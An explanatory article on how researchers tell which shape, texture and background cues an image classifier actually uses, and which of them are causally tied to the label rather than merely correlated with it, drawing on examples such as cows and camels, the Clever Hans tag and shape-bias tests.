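# Causal explanation of image classifiers: telling shape, texture and background cues that cause a label from those that only correlate with it

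## Cues, labels and two meanings of "causal"

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "camel". The label with the highest score is its prediction. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train them on pictures that people have labelled, repeatedly making small adjustments to the numbers so that the scores better match the labels. They then measure accuracy on other pictures, usually a random share of the same collection that they kept out of training.

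During training, the network receives a grid of pixel values and a label such as "cow", but no information about why the picture has that label. It can learn to use any property of the grid that helps predict the label. Causal explanation of image classifiers tries to find out which properties the network uses, and to separate those with a lasting connection to the label from those that only accompanied it in the training pictures.

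Such a property is a cue. Shape is the contours and spatial arrangement of an object. Most people can recognise a teapot from its outline alone. Global shape is the overall outline and layout, while local shape is the form of the parts, such as the curve of the spout. Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay roughly the same from one patch to the next, like the knit of a woollen jumper. Colour has its ordinary meaning, as in the yellow of a ripe lemon. The background is every part of the image outside the labelled object, such as the pavement and shop front behind a parked bicycle. In ordinary photographs these cues mostly point to the same label, so researchers use artificial pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin, to find out which of them a classifier follows.

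### Cows on grass, camels on sand

In an invented example, someone trains a classifier on 100 photographs, 50 of cows and 50 of camels. Of the cows, 47 stand on grass and three on sand. Of the camels, 48 stand on sand and two on grass. The background therefore matches the animal in 95 photographs. The classifier could learn a rule that outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand and ignores the animal. It could also learn a rule that ignores the background and uses the animal's shape, which it would identify correctly 85% of the time because some animals are far away or half hidden. Both rules are then tested on 100 new photographs from another place, and the background matches the animal in only 20 of them.

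| Rule | Accuracy on the training photographs | Accuracy on the new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 20% |
| Shape only | 85% | 85% |

A training procedure that rewards accuracy on the first set favours the background rule by ten points. Combining the rules does not help much either. If the shape rule's errors are independent of the background, the two rules disagree on about 18 of the training photographs, and the background rule is right on about 14 of those. A classifier that uses only the two rules' outputs is therefore most accurate on these data if it always follows the background rule.

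Real networks show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs. Its accuracy was about 94% on test pictures with the same colouring and about 46% on pictures with the colouring reversed. A rule based only on colour would have scored close to zero on the reversed set, so the network had also learned something else about the animals, though not enough to outweigh fur colour.

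An ordinary test set may not reveal that a classifier relies on a cue that only correlates with the label, because it shares the regularities of the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to separate stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the objects were moved. A rule based on shape, a rule based on location and a rule that counted white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the first test. Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on the usual test data but fails under more demanding conditions.

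The cow and camel example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which presents it as a thought experiment. The closest real observation is a set of three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five tags included "beach" and "water", and in one picture "mammal", but never "cow". Some later papers confuse the two sources. For example, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly says that Beery and colleagues trained a network on cows and camels.

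Their measurements are better evidence than three photographs. They trained a network on animal pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and 41% of pictures from cameras in new places, although the region and the species were the same. Lighting and camera type also varied from place to place, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the background.

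### Observing and intervening

The theory of causal models provides terms for describing what goes wrong in these cases. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that describe how each is produced by its causes. Its graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its worked example. The flame depends on the gas level and on whether someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame.

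Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. For example, somebody who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the arrow from the flame to the meat.

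P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. Of the 100 invented training photographs, 49 have grass in the background and 47 of those show cows, so P(cow | background = grass) is 47/49, or about 96%. The kind of animal influences where it stands, and not the other way round, so if someone moved all 100 animals onto grass, 50 would still be cows and P(cow | do(background = grass)) would be 50%.

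Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what an observer can infer about Y from seeing X, and intervention questions concern what happens to Y if someone changes X. Counterfactual questions concern what Y would have been had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. Pearl argues that no amount of information from a lower level can answer a question from a higher one. Observational data cannot answer intervention questions without added causal assumptions. Even a controlled drug trial does not reveal how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it, since nobody can rerun the trial on that patient without the drug.

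Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for a trained classifier than for a patient, because a classifier in normal use is a fixed function and anyone with access to it can run it again on an altered copy of the same photograph. If the copy differs from the original only in its background, comparing the two outputs shows how that change affects the prediction for that photograph. It is hard, however, to change the background without changing anything else.

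### Does the cue drive the output, or the label?

In discussions of image classifiers, "causal" can refer to either of two relations. Penzel and Denzler draw a graph that contains the true label Y, some other property X of the image, and the prediction Ŷ. The first relation is whether changing X changes Ŷ, which depends on the classifier. The second is whether X has a causal tie to Y, which depends on the world and how people photograph it, for example whether cows stand in pastures when they are photographed. The answers to these two questions are independent of each other, and correlations are a poor guide to both.

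The shape rule from the table shows how recorded outputs alone can mislead an auditor into concluding that the background matters a great deal. The rule ignores the background by construction, but on the training photographs it outputs "cow" for about 82% of the pictures with grass and 19% of those with sand, because most of the cows are on grass. Setting the background shows that it has no effect on this rule, which outputs "cow" for about half of the 100 animals whether all are placed on grass or all on sand. The background rule, by contrast, outputs "cow" for all 100 on grass and for none on sand.

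A feature can correlate with a prediction because it helps to produce it, or because both depend on something that is not among the candidate features. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) count only the first case as an explanation of the classifier's behaviour, and they object that standard measures of "feature importance" do not separate the two. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most methods that divide a prediction among its input features still compute associations, and they become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state.

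*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example from outside vision. It used health-survey records of about 25,000 people to predict death within five years, with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. A scoring method that breaks the correlations between features correctly gave body mass index no importance. A method that preserves those correlations gave it some, because it correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of score true to the model and the second true to the data. Scores of the first kind answer the question about the classifier, but scores of the second kind don't fully answer the question about the world, because they can reflect the correlations in a dataset perfectly without showing which are causal.

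### Used cues and valid cues

A cue is used if changing it, with the rest of the image held fixed, changes the classifier's output. A cue is valid if its link to the label rests on a causal mechanism that should hold wherever the classifier will be deployed. Experiments on the classifier can settle whether it uses a cue, but they cannot establish on their own that the cue is valid, because validity depends on the task and the world.

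A spurious correlation is an association that comes from how the data arose or how people selected them, and that can vanish in other settings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water. Others arise only during data collection, as when one photographer's signature happens to appear on the pictures of a single class.

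Use and validity combine in four ways. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates two of them with a pair of classifiers. Both learned to recognise horses and other objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both scored well. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, which is text unrelated to horses. One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Its "horse" score fell sharply when the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, and its prediction switched from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. For this classifier, the tag is used but not valid. The other classifier was a deep neural network, and removing the tag left its decision virtually unchanged,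 so for this network the tag is neither used nor valid. The photographs alone could not have revealed this difference, because both classifiers learned from the same ones. For aeroplanes, however, the network relied on the artificial padding at the image border.

A cue can also be valid and go unused. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class had a 0 above a car and the other had a 1 above a truck, so either half was enough to predict the class. They then shuffled one half at a time across the images. The trained networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but their performance did not change when the vehicles were. The networks had not used the vehicles, which were the valid cue for anyone who wanted a truck detector.

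Developers hope for the fourth combination, in which the cue is both valid and used. The shape rule in the table is an example if the task is to name the animal.

An audit looks first for cues that the classifier uses but that are not valid, because they produce the collapse in the right-hand column of the table. It should also look for valid cues that the classifier does not use. The two problems often occur together but need different repairs. Removing a source tag from the training pictures, for example, does not guarantee that the classifier will start using the horse. Invalid cues that the classifier does not use are harmless for now, but it could start using them after retraining.

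### Several names for one failure

The research communities that study this failure seldom cite one another. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured". The names for the failure overlap in meaning but are not quite synonyms.

"Shortcut learning" and the "Clever Hans effect" both refer to the rule that the classifier ends up with. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts had apparently confirmed the ability. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells the story, Pfungst explained the horse's success with a simple intervention, using questioners who did not know the answer. Hans then failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture.

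A "spurious correlation" is a pattern in the data, which a classifier may or may not exploit. Some authors call the misleading cue a "confounder". In causal inference, however, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, and Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for that meaning.

"Simplicity bias" is a property of the learner, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple functions. It offers one explanation for why networks learn shortcuts. In some of the synthetic datasets that Shah and colleagues built, networks relied on the simplest feature even where more complex ones predicted the label better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between a rule's complexity and the errors it prevents. On this account, more training data can move a network from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature,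 once the reduction in errors outweighs the added complexity. In other conditions more data does harm, because it makes complex but unreliable cues worth learning. More photographs of the same kind would not fix the cow and camel classifier, since in that collection the background is the better predictor and presumably also the simpler one.

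## Deciding which cues ought to count

An auditor's first step is to list the valid cues. This requires finding out why the pictures look as they do and how they were labelled. Image datasets seldom include these facts about farms, hospitals, cameras and annotators.

### Does the object make the picture, or the picture make the label?

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use the example of a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movement that leaves a 7 on the paper. The label causes the image, so a classifier that predicts the label from the image infers a cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. Similarly, being a cow gives an animal its outline and coat, which affect the pixels of a photograph.

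Other researchers start from how people build datasets. An annotator looks at a finished picture and types "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one student argues that most image classification is causal because the pixels lead to the annotation and the classifier imitates the annotator. The other student points to an exception, an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy.

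The two accounts use "label" for different things, and *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) includes both meanings in one graph. The true class produces the image's features, and an annotator uses those features to choose the recorded label. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) adds that the recorded label never causes the image, because correcting a typing error in the label file doesn't change the photograph.

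In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. An edit could change how a dermatologist sorts photographs of skin lesions into "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant", so in that case the image causes the label. It could not change a biopsy result, because the laboratory examines the tissue. The biopsy label stands for the disease that gave the lesion its appearance, so the causal arrow runs from label to image. The direction can therefore differ for the same photographs, depending on how they were labelled. Radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have used blood tests as well as the scan.

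On the annotator account, a cue causes the label if changing it in the picture would change what the annotator writes. Giving a cow a camel's outline would change the label. Changing the texture of its coat probably would not, although stripes matter a great deal for telling a zebra from a horse. Swapping the pasture for a beach makes no difference if the cow is in plain view, but it might if the cow is a distant brown smudge. On the anticausal account, the auditor asks whether the class produces the cue, because no cue in the picture causes the label. Being a cow produces the outline and the coat, but it produces the pasture only indirectly, through what cows eat and where farmers keep them.

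The accounts also differ in what should stay constant from place to place. If annotators follow the same rules everywhere, P(label | image) stays the same. In the anticausal case the stable quantity is P(image | class), and Bayes' rule gives

P(class | image) = P(image | class) × P(class) / P(image),

which changes with how common the class is. Suppose the shape rule from the cow and camel example is right for 85% of cows and 85% of camels. Where the two animals are equally common, 85% of its "cow" outputs are correct. Where only one animal in ten is a cow, the figure is 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135), or about 39%. Cows look the same in both places, so shape is still a valid cue, but it deserves less weight against the rarity of cows.

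### Common causes and selection

A cue and a label can be correlated even when neither affects the other. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trace such correlations to a common cause or to selection.

When a cue and a label share a cause, the graph is cue ← common cause → label. A region's climate affects both what grows there and which animals people keep, so the graph is background ← region → animal. If a photographer specialises in horse shows and stamps every picture, the graph is source tag ← photographer → horse. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a network that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals but had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position varies between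 hospitals. If pneumonia is also more common at one hospital than another, the graph is token position ← hospital → pneumonia.

With selection, the arrows point the other way, from the cue and the label to inclusion in the collection. A collection might start with 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of cow or camel with grass or sand, so the background carries no information about the animal. An editor then keeps every cow on grass and every camel on sand because they look typical, but only five of each unusual combination. The editor's choices alone make the background match the animal in 95% of the 210 remaining pictures.

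*Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) draws this graph for cows and camels and describes two hypothetical image collections. The first combines cows from organic farms in France with camels from Middle Eastern deserts, so a green background separates the animals well. The second combines cows from semi-arid African grassland with camels from the Sahara. Background colour separates these animals much less well because the African grass turns beige in the dry season.

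Castro and colleagues point out that selection creates a new association between image and label only when it depends on both. Choosing pictures by label alone changes how common each label is, while choosing by image alone changes which kinds of image appear. They give curated benchmarks as an example of selection on both.

A common cause does not always make a cue invalid. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the range of the tide. Artificially brightening the night would not raise the tide, but moonlight would still predict tides fairly well next year because the moon's orbit is stable. The metal token is a bad cue because the next hospital may place it somewhere else.

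### Why the photographs cannot settle it

Suppose an auditor has only the backgrounds and recorded labels of the 100 cow and camel photographs, and 47 of the 49 pictures with grass are labeled "cow". These counts could have arisen in at least two ways.

| Graph | How the labels arose | "Cow" labels if someone had put all 100 animals on grass before labelling |
|---|---|---|
| background ← animal → label | Annotators looked at the animal | 50 |
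| background → label | Annotators worked from tiny thumbnails and went by the scenery | about 96 |

More records of the same kind would make the counts more precise but wouldn't show which graph is right. As Schölkopf and colleagues explain, causal graphs imply conditional independences in the data (two variables that become unrelated once a third is known), and with only two variables there are none to test. Recording the animal's outline as well would help. Under the first graph, the auditor should learn nothing more about the label from the background once the outline is known. But that test depends on the few pictures in which outline and background disagree, and tests of this kind usually can't rule out all but one graph.

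Some researchers are more hopeful about observational data. Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (*Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, 2016) trained a classifier to guess the causal direction between two variables from samples of both. They then applied it to collections of photographs and found that its guesses helped separate features of objects from features of their surroundings. This is evidence that images carry some causal signal, but a tendency across many features is weak evidence about any one cue.

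Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property would not change its output. They show that ordinary data can reveal whether a predictor has a statistical pattern that invariance requires, but a predictor can have the pattern without being invariant. The pattern and the training rules built on it depend on the causal graph, so the analyst has to commit to a graph first.

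### A definition that starts from pixels

So far, the list of candidate cues has come from a person who already thinks in terms of shapes and backgrounds. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines the cause of a behaviour without such a list. The behaviour T is anything that follows from seeing an image I, such as an annotator typing "cow" or a neuron firing. Hidden conditions may influence both the image and the behaviour. Manipulating the image, written man(I = i), means changing its pixels without changing the hidden conditions.

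They then sort all possible images in two ways:

- Images i and j are in the same observational class if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), so that the behaviour is equally likely after either one in ordinary records.
- They are in the same causal class if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), so that the behaviour is equally likely when an experimenter supplies the image.

The visual cause of T is the variable whose value gives an image's causal class.

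Their running example uses small black-and-white images and two hidden coin tosses. Heads on the first coin puts a vertical bar in the image, and heads on the second puts in a horizontal bar. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. Heads on the first coin also makes it more likely, but not through the image. With invented numbers, the behaviour might have a base rate of 10%, with a horizontal bar adding 50 percentage points and heads on the first coin adding 30.

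| Bars in the image | Probability of T in ordinary records | Probability of T when an experimenter supplies the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 60% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

In the last column, the first coin lands heads half the time whatever the image contains, so it adds 15 points to every row. The vertical bar predicts well in the records but has no effect in the experiment, so the four observational classes merge into two causal ones.

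Chalupka and colleagues prove that in almost all models of this form, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, so each causal class consists of whole observational classes. Exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. For example, if the horizontal bar and the first coin each added 40 points, the recorded rate would be 50% both for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar, although an experiment would give 30% and 70% respectively.

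Under the theorem, an investigator needs to experiment on only one image from each observational class, because the result holds for every other image in the class. This avoids many experiments when many images share the same probability, but none when every image has its own. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. In a simulation of the bars, Chalupka and colleagues trained a system to alter images to switch the behaviour on or off. It failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% after twenty rounds of experiments, when it was changing the horizontal bars but not the vertical ones.

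The definition assumes that the behaviour comes after the image, so it suits labels assigned by annotators but not labels taken from biopsies. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, but seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. Chalupka and colleagues describe standard vision datasets as "already causal data" because people assigned the labels by looking at the images.

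Hand-labelled photographs can teach a network spurious cues. An annotator would correctly label a cow on a beach, but the cow and camel collection has too few such pictures to teach a network to do the same. This shortage would be a problem even if no hidden condition influenced the annotator.

### Is the foreground causal and the background not?

Many methods assume an answer without doing this analysis. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) explicitly assumes that the foreground causally determines the label and the background determines some other attribute. This is true by construction for one of its test sets, whose makers pasted birds onto scenes of land or water. In general, neither the foreground nor the background always plays the role assumed for it.

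Some invalid cues are part of the object itself, as fur colour was in the experiment with dark cats and light dogs. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, studied networks that judge from drone pictures whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. Readiness depends on the diameter of the head. The diameter of the whole plant is also a foreground feature, but it does not reveal the size of the head. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, criticise most causal methods for treating the background as the confounder by default and neglecting confusions between objects.

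Texture, colour and surroundings can all be sound evidence. A satellite image labelled "forest" contains no object to cut out, and the texture of the canopy is much of what the label means. A skin disease can make a lesion's colour uneven, so a classifier restricted to outlines would discard evidence that dermatologists use. Many fungi grow only in certain conditions, so the leaf litter or wood around them may help identify them.

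Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested classifiers on whole and cropped pictures of fungi. Accuracy, averaged over species, was 47.6% for a network that saw whole pictures and 45.0% for one trained and tested on crops around the fungus. Cropping reduced the accuracy of a second model, which had not been trained on crops, from 18.6% to 13.6%. They caution that their automatic cropping was cruder on fungi than on other subjects, so removing the habitat from the picture may not explain the whole drop.

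### The case for context, and the case against

People also use context to infer what an object is when half of it is hidden, as the review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes. Context helps classifiers in a similar way. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on objects cut out of their natural surroundings, and accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed from the picture instead, six representative models still named the right class 13.3% of the time on average. Janouskova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

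*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, relying on a spurious feature can lower the error as long as conditions stay the same. The background rule for cows and camels illustrated the same effect.

The argument against using context is that conditions change, and the losses can then be far larger than the gains. Janouskova and colleagues trained a network on whole photographs, then tested it on both whole pictures and crops around the object. Cropping made almost no difference to accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set, which has 1,000 classes (82.4% against 82.2%). It raised accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, and from 25.7% to 39.3% on ObjectNet, whose makers deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints.

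The ObjectNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the gain may come from enlarging the object. Trimming the margins of every picture, without locating the object, brought accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%. The same trimming reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A, where locating the object clearly mattered.

Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every link between object and background spurious. Their method classifies both the whole picture and the crop, then keeps the answer with the higher confidence, weighted by how much the region looks like an object. On ImageNet it did slightly better than the whole picture alone. But misleading backgrounds can make it less accurate than the crop alone. On a synthetic set of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and test, it scored 83.0%, compared with 94.3% for crops alone and 37.9% for whole pictures.

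Whether a cue ought to count depends on where people will use the classifier. Leaf litter is good evidence for an app that identifies mushrooms where they grow, but relying on it is useless or even harmful if users photograph their harvest on the kitchen table. Veitch and colleagues likewise treat "spurious" as a judgement that the analyst has to make for each application.

In practice, researchers seldom use a causal graph to make that judgement. Bell and Wang examined 65 papers on spurious correlations and found very few that relied on causal definitions. They identified four working criteria in these papers: whether a cue is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. All four count against the metal token. The criteria conflict for the mushroom's habitat. An expert would use it and it may well generalise, but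 relying on it could poison someone who finds a toxic species in an unusual place.

### Questions for each cue

Castro and colleagues advise reconstructing how a dataset was produced before drawing its causal graph. For a single cue, this means answering five questions. The recording date of the cauliflower pictures is a useful test case because it leaves traces in the image, such as how bright the weather was that day, and also indicates how far the plants have grown.

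1. **Where did the label come from?** An annotator may have seen only the image, or the image and other records, or neither. The cauliflower data include measurements that people took in the field, so an edit to a drone picture would not have changed them.
2. **Does the cue affect the label, or the class produce the cue?** Neither holds for the date. A ripe cauliflower does not set the calendar, and writing a later date on a picture ripens nothing.
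3. **If not, what connects them?** The auditor should name the common cause or the selection step. Here it is the planting schedule: the plants in one field grow through the same weeks, so later pictures show riper heads.
4. **Will that connection hold where people will use the classifier?** It may hold for the same field in the same season. It fails for a farm that planted a month later.
5. **What does a mistake cost, and does the picture contain better evidence?** A farmer who trusts the date cuts unripe heads. Head diameter is the better cue, but the plant's own leaves often cover the head, so the auditor also has to ask whether a classifier without the date could still estimate it.

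## Setting shape against texture in one image

After deciding which cues should count, an auditor still has to find out which ones the classifier uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests shape against texture with pictures made so that the two cues point to different labels.

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan a picture with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. Many researchers believed that these layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Other evidence suggested that a network might not need whole shapes. One CNN that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

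### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, bottle, clock and car. For each category they collected ten photographs of single objects on a white background (160 in all) and three pictures of textures (48 in all). For animals, the texture was typically a close-up of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the bottle texture is a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a network that cannot recognise elephant skin on its own is unlikely to use it to classify a mixed picture.

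They then merged object pictures with texture pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained network to compare images. It adjusts the pixels of a new image until the network's responses at each position resemble its responses to the object picture, which preserves the layout of the contours. At the same time, it matches the correlations among those responses, pooled over the whole image, to those of the texture picture, which adds the texture wherever it fits. The result might be a cat covered in wrinkled grey elephant skin.

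The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 pairs. The researchers made 1,280 hybrids, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category. In 80 of them both cues belong to the same category, so the other 1,200 contain a conflict. The researchers set both cues themselves and paired every shape category with every texture category equally often, so the two cues are uncorrelated across the full set, unlike in ordinary photographs. If a network's answers follow the texture category, the network uses the texture or something else that style transfer carried over with it.

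The networks assign each image one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, many of which are narrower than the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues mapped these labels to the categories with WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat".

Ten people also classified all 1,280 hybrids. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the hybrid for 200, and a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with the networks fairer. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

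The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers. Its answers matched the shape category for 11.7% of the hybrids and the texture category for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither.

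In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant". These figures describe CNNs designed from 2012 to 2015 and trained on ImageNet. A larger ResNet trained on a different dataset, Open Images, was also biased towards texture.

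### Where the lean towards texture comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training pictures made classifiers rely on texture. In support of this, a ResNet-50 they trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles reached a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues compared this explanation with several others.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs find shape hard to learn by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In the cleanest set, each picture was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

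Standard training, though, does little to make a network rely on outlines, because it cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of the area, and enlarges it. A piece of a cow's flank shows hide but no outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger pieces, altered the colours, blurred the pictures and added noise. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

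| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Add colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Add blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Add noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Use pieces of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alter more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
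| Train three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The same architecture went from a clear lean towards texture to a moderate lean towards shape and lost 5.5 points of ordinary accuracy in the process.

The training objective (what the training procedure rewards) had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, scored 37.0%, while one trained on labels in the usual way scored 21.9%. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably account for most of the difference. Architecture also had little effect. A ResNet-50 scored 23.2% with its ordinary convolutions and 20.2% when they were replaced with attention, which weights nearby positions by their content. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

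A network with a low score can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the two categories from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape of 77.9% of the hybrids and the texture of 65.6%. Some of the shape information then disappeared in the layers that produce the final answer.

### Scores of later models

Newer models cover most of the range between the old CNNs and people. The table combines figures from Geirhos and colleagues with figures from three other papers: *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

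| Model | Type | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | Vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions | 60% |
| ViT-22B | Vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers | 87% |
| ResNet-50 on a "developmental diet" | CNN trained on gradually clearer pictures | 90% |
| Parti | Image generator used as a classifier | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generator used as a classifier | 93% |
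| People | | 96% |
| Imagen | Image generator used as a classifier | 99% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. The two in the table differ from ResNet-50 in size and training data as well as architecture, so any difference in their scores cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

Lu and colleagues' "developmental diet" supports Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that the training pictures matter most. It imitates the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25 by increasing the pictures' sharpness, contrast and colour during training. The network in the table was trained on the strongest version. A network trained on a milder version had a shape bias of 70%, compared with 34% for a conventionally trained network, and was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures (65.0% against 63.0%). The contrast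 schedule contributed most, producing a shape bias of 73% on its own, while the sharpness schedule alone produced 41%. Language may help too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language to guide the training of small networks moved their answers from texture towards shape.

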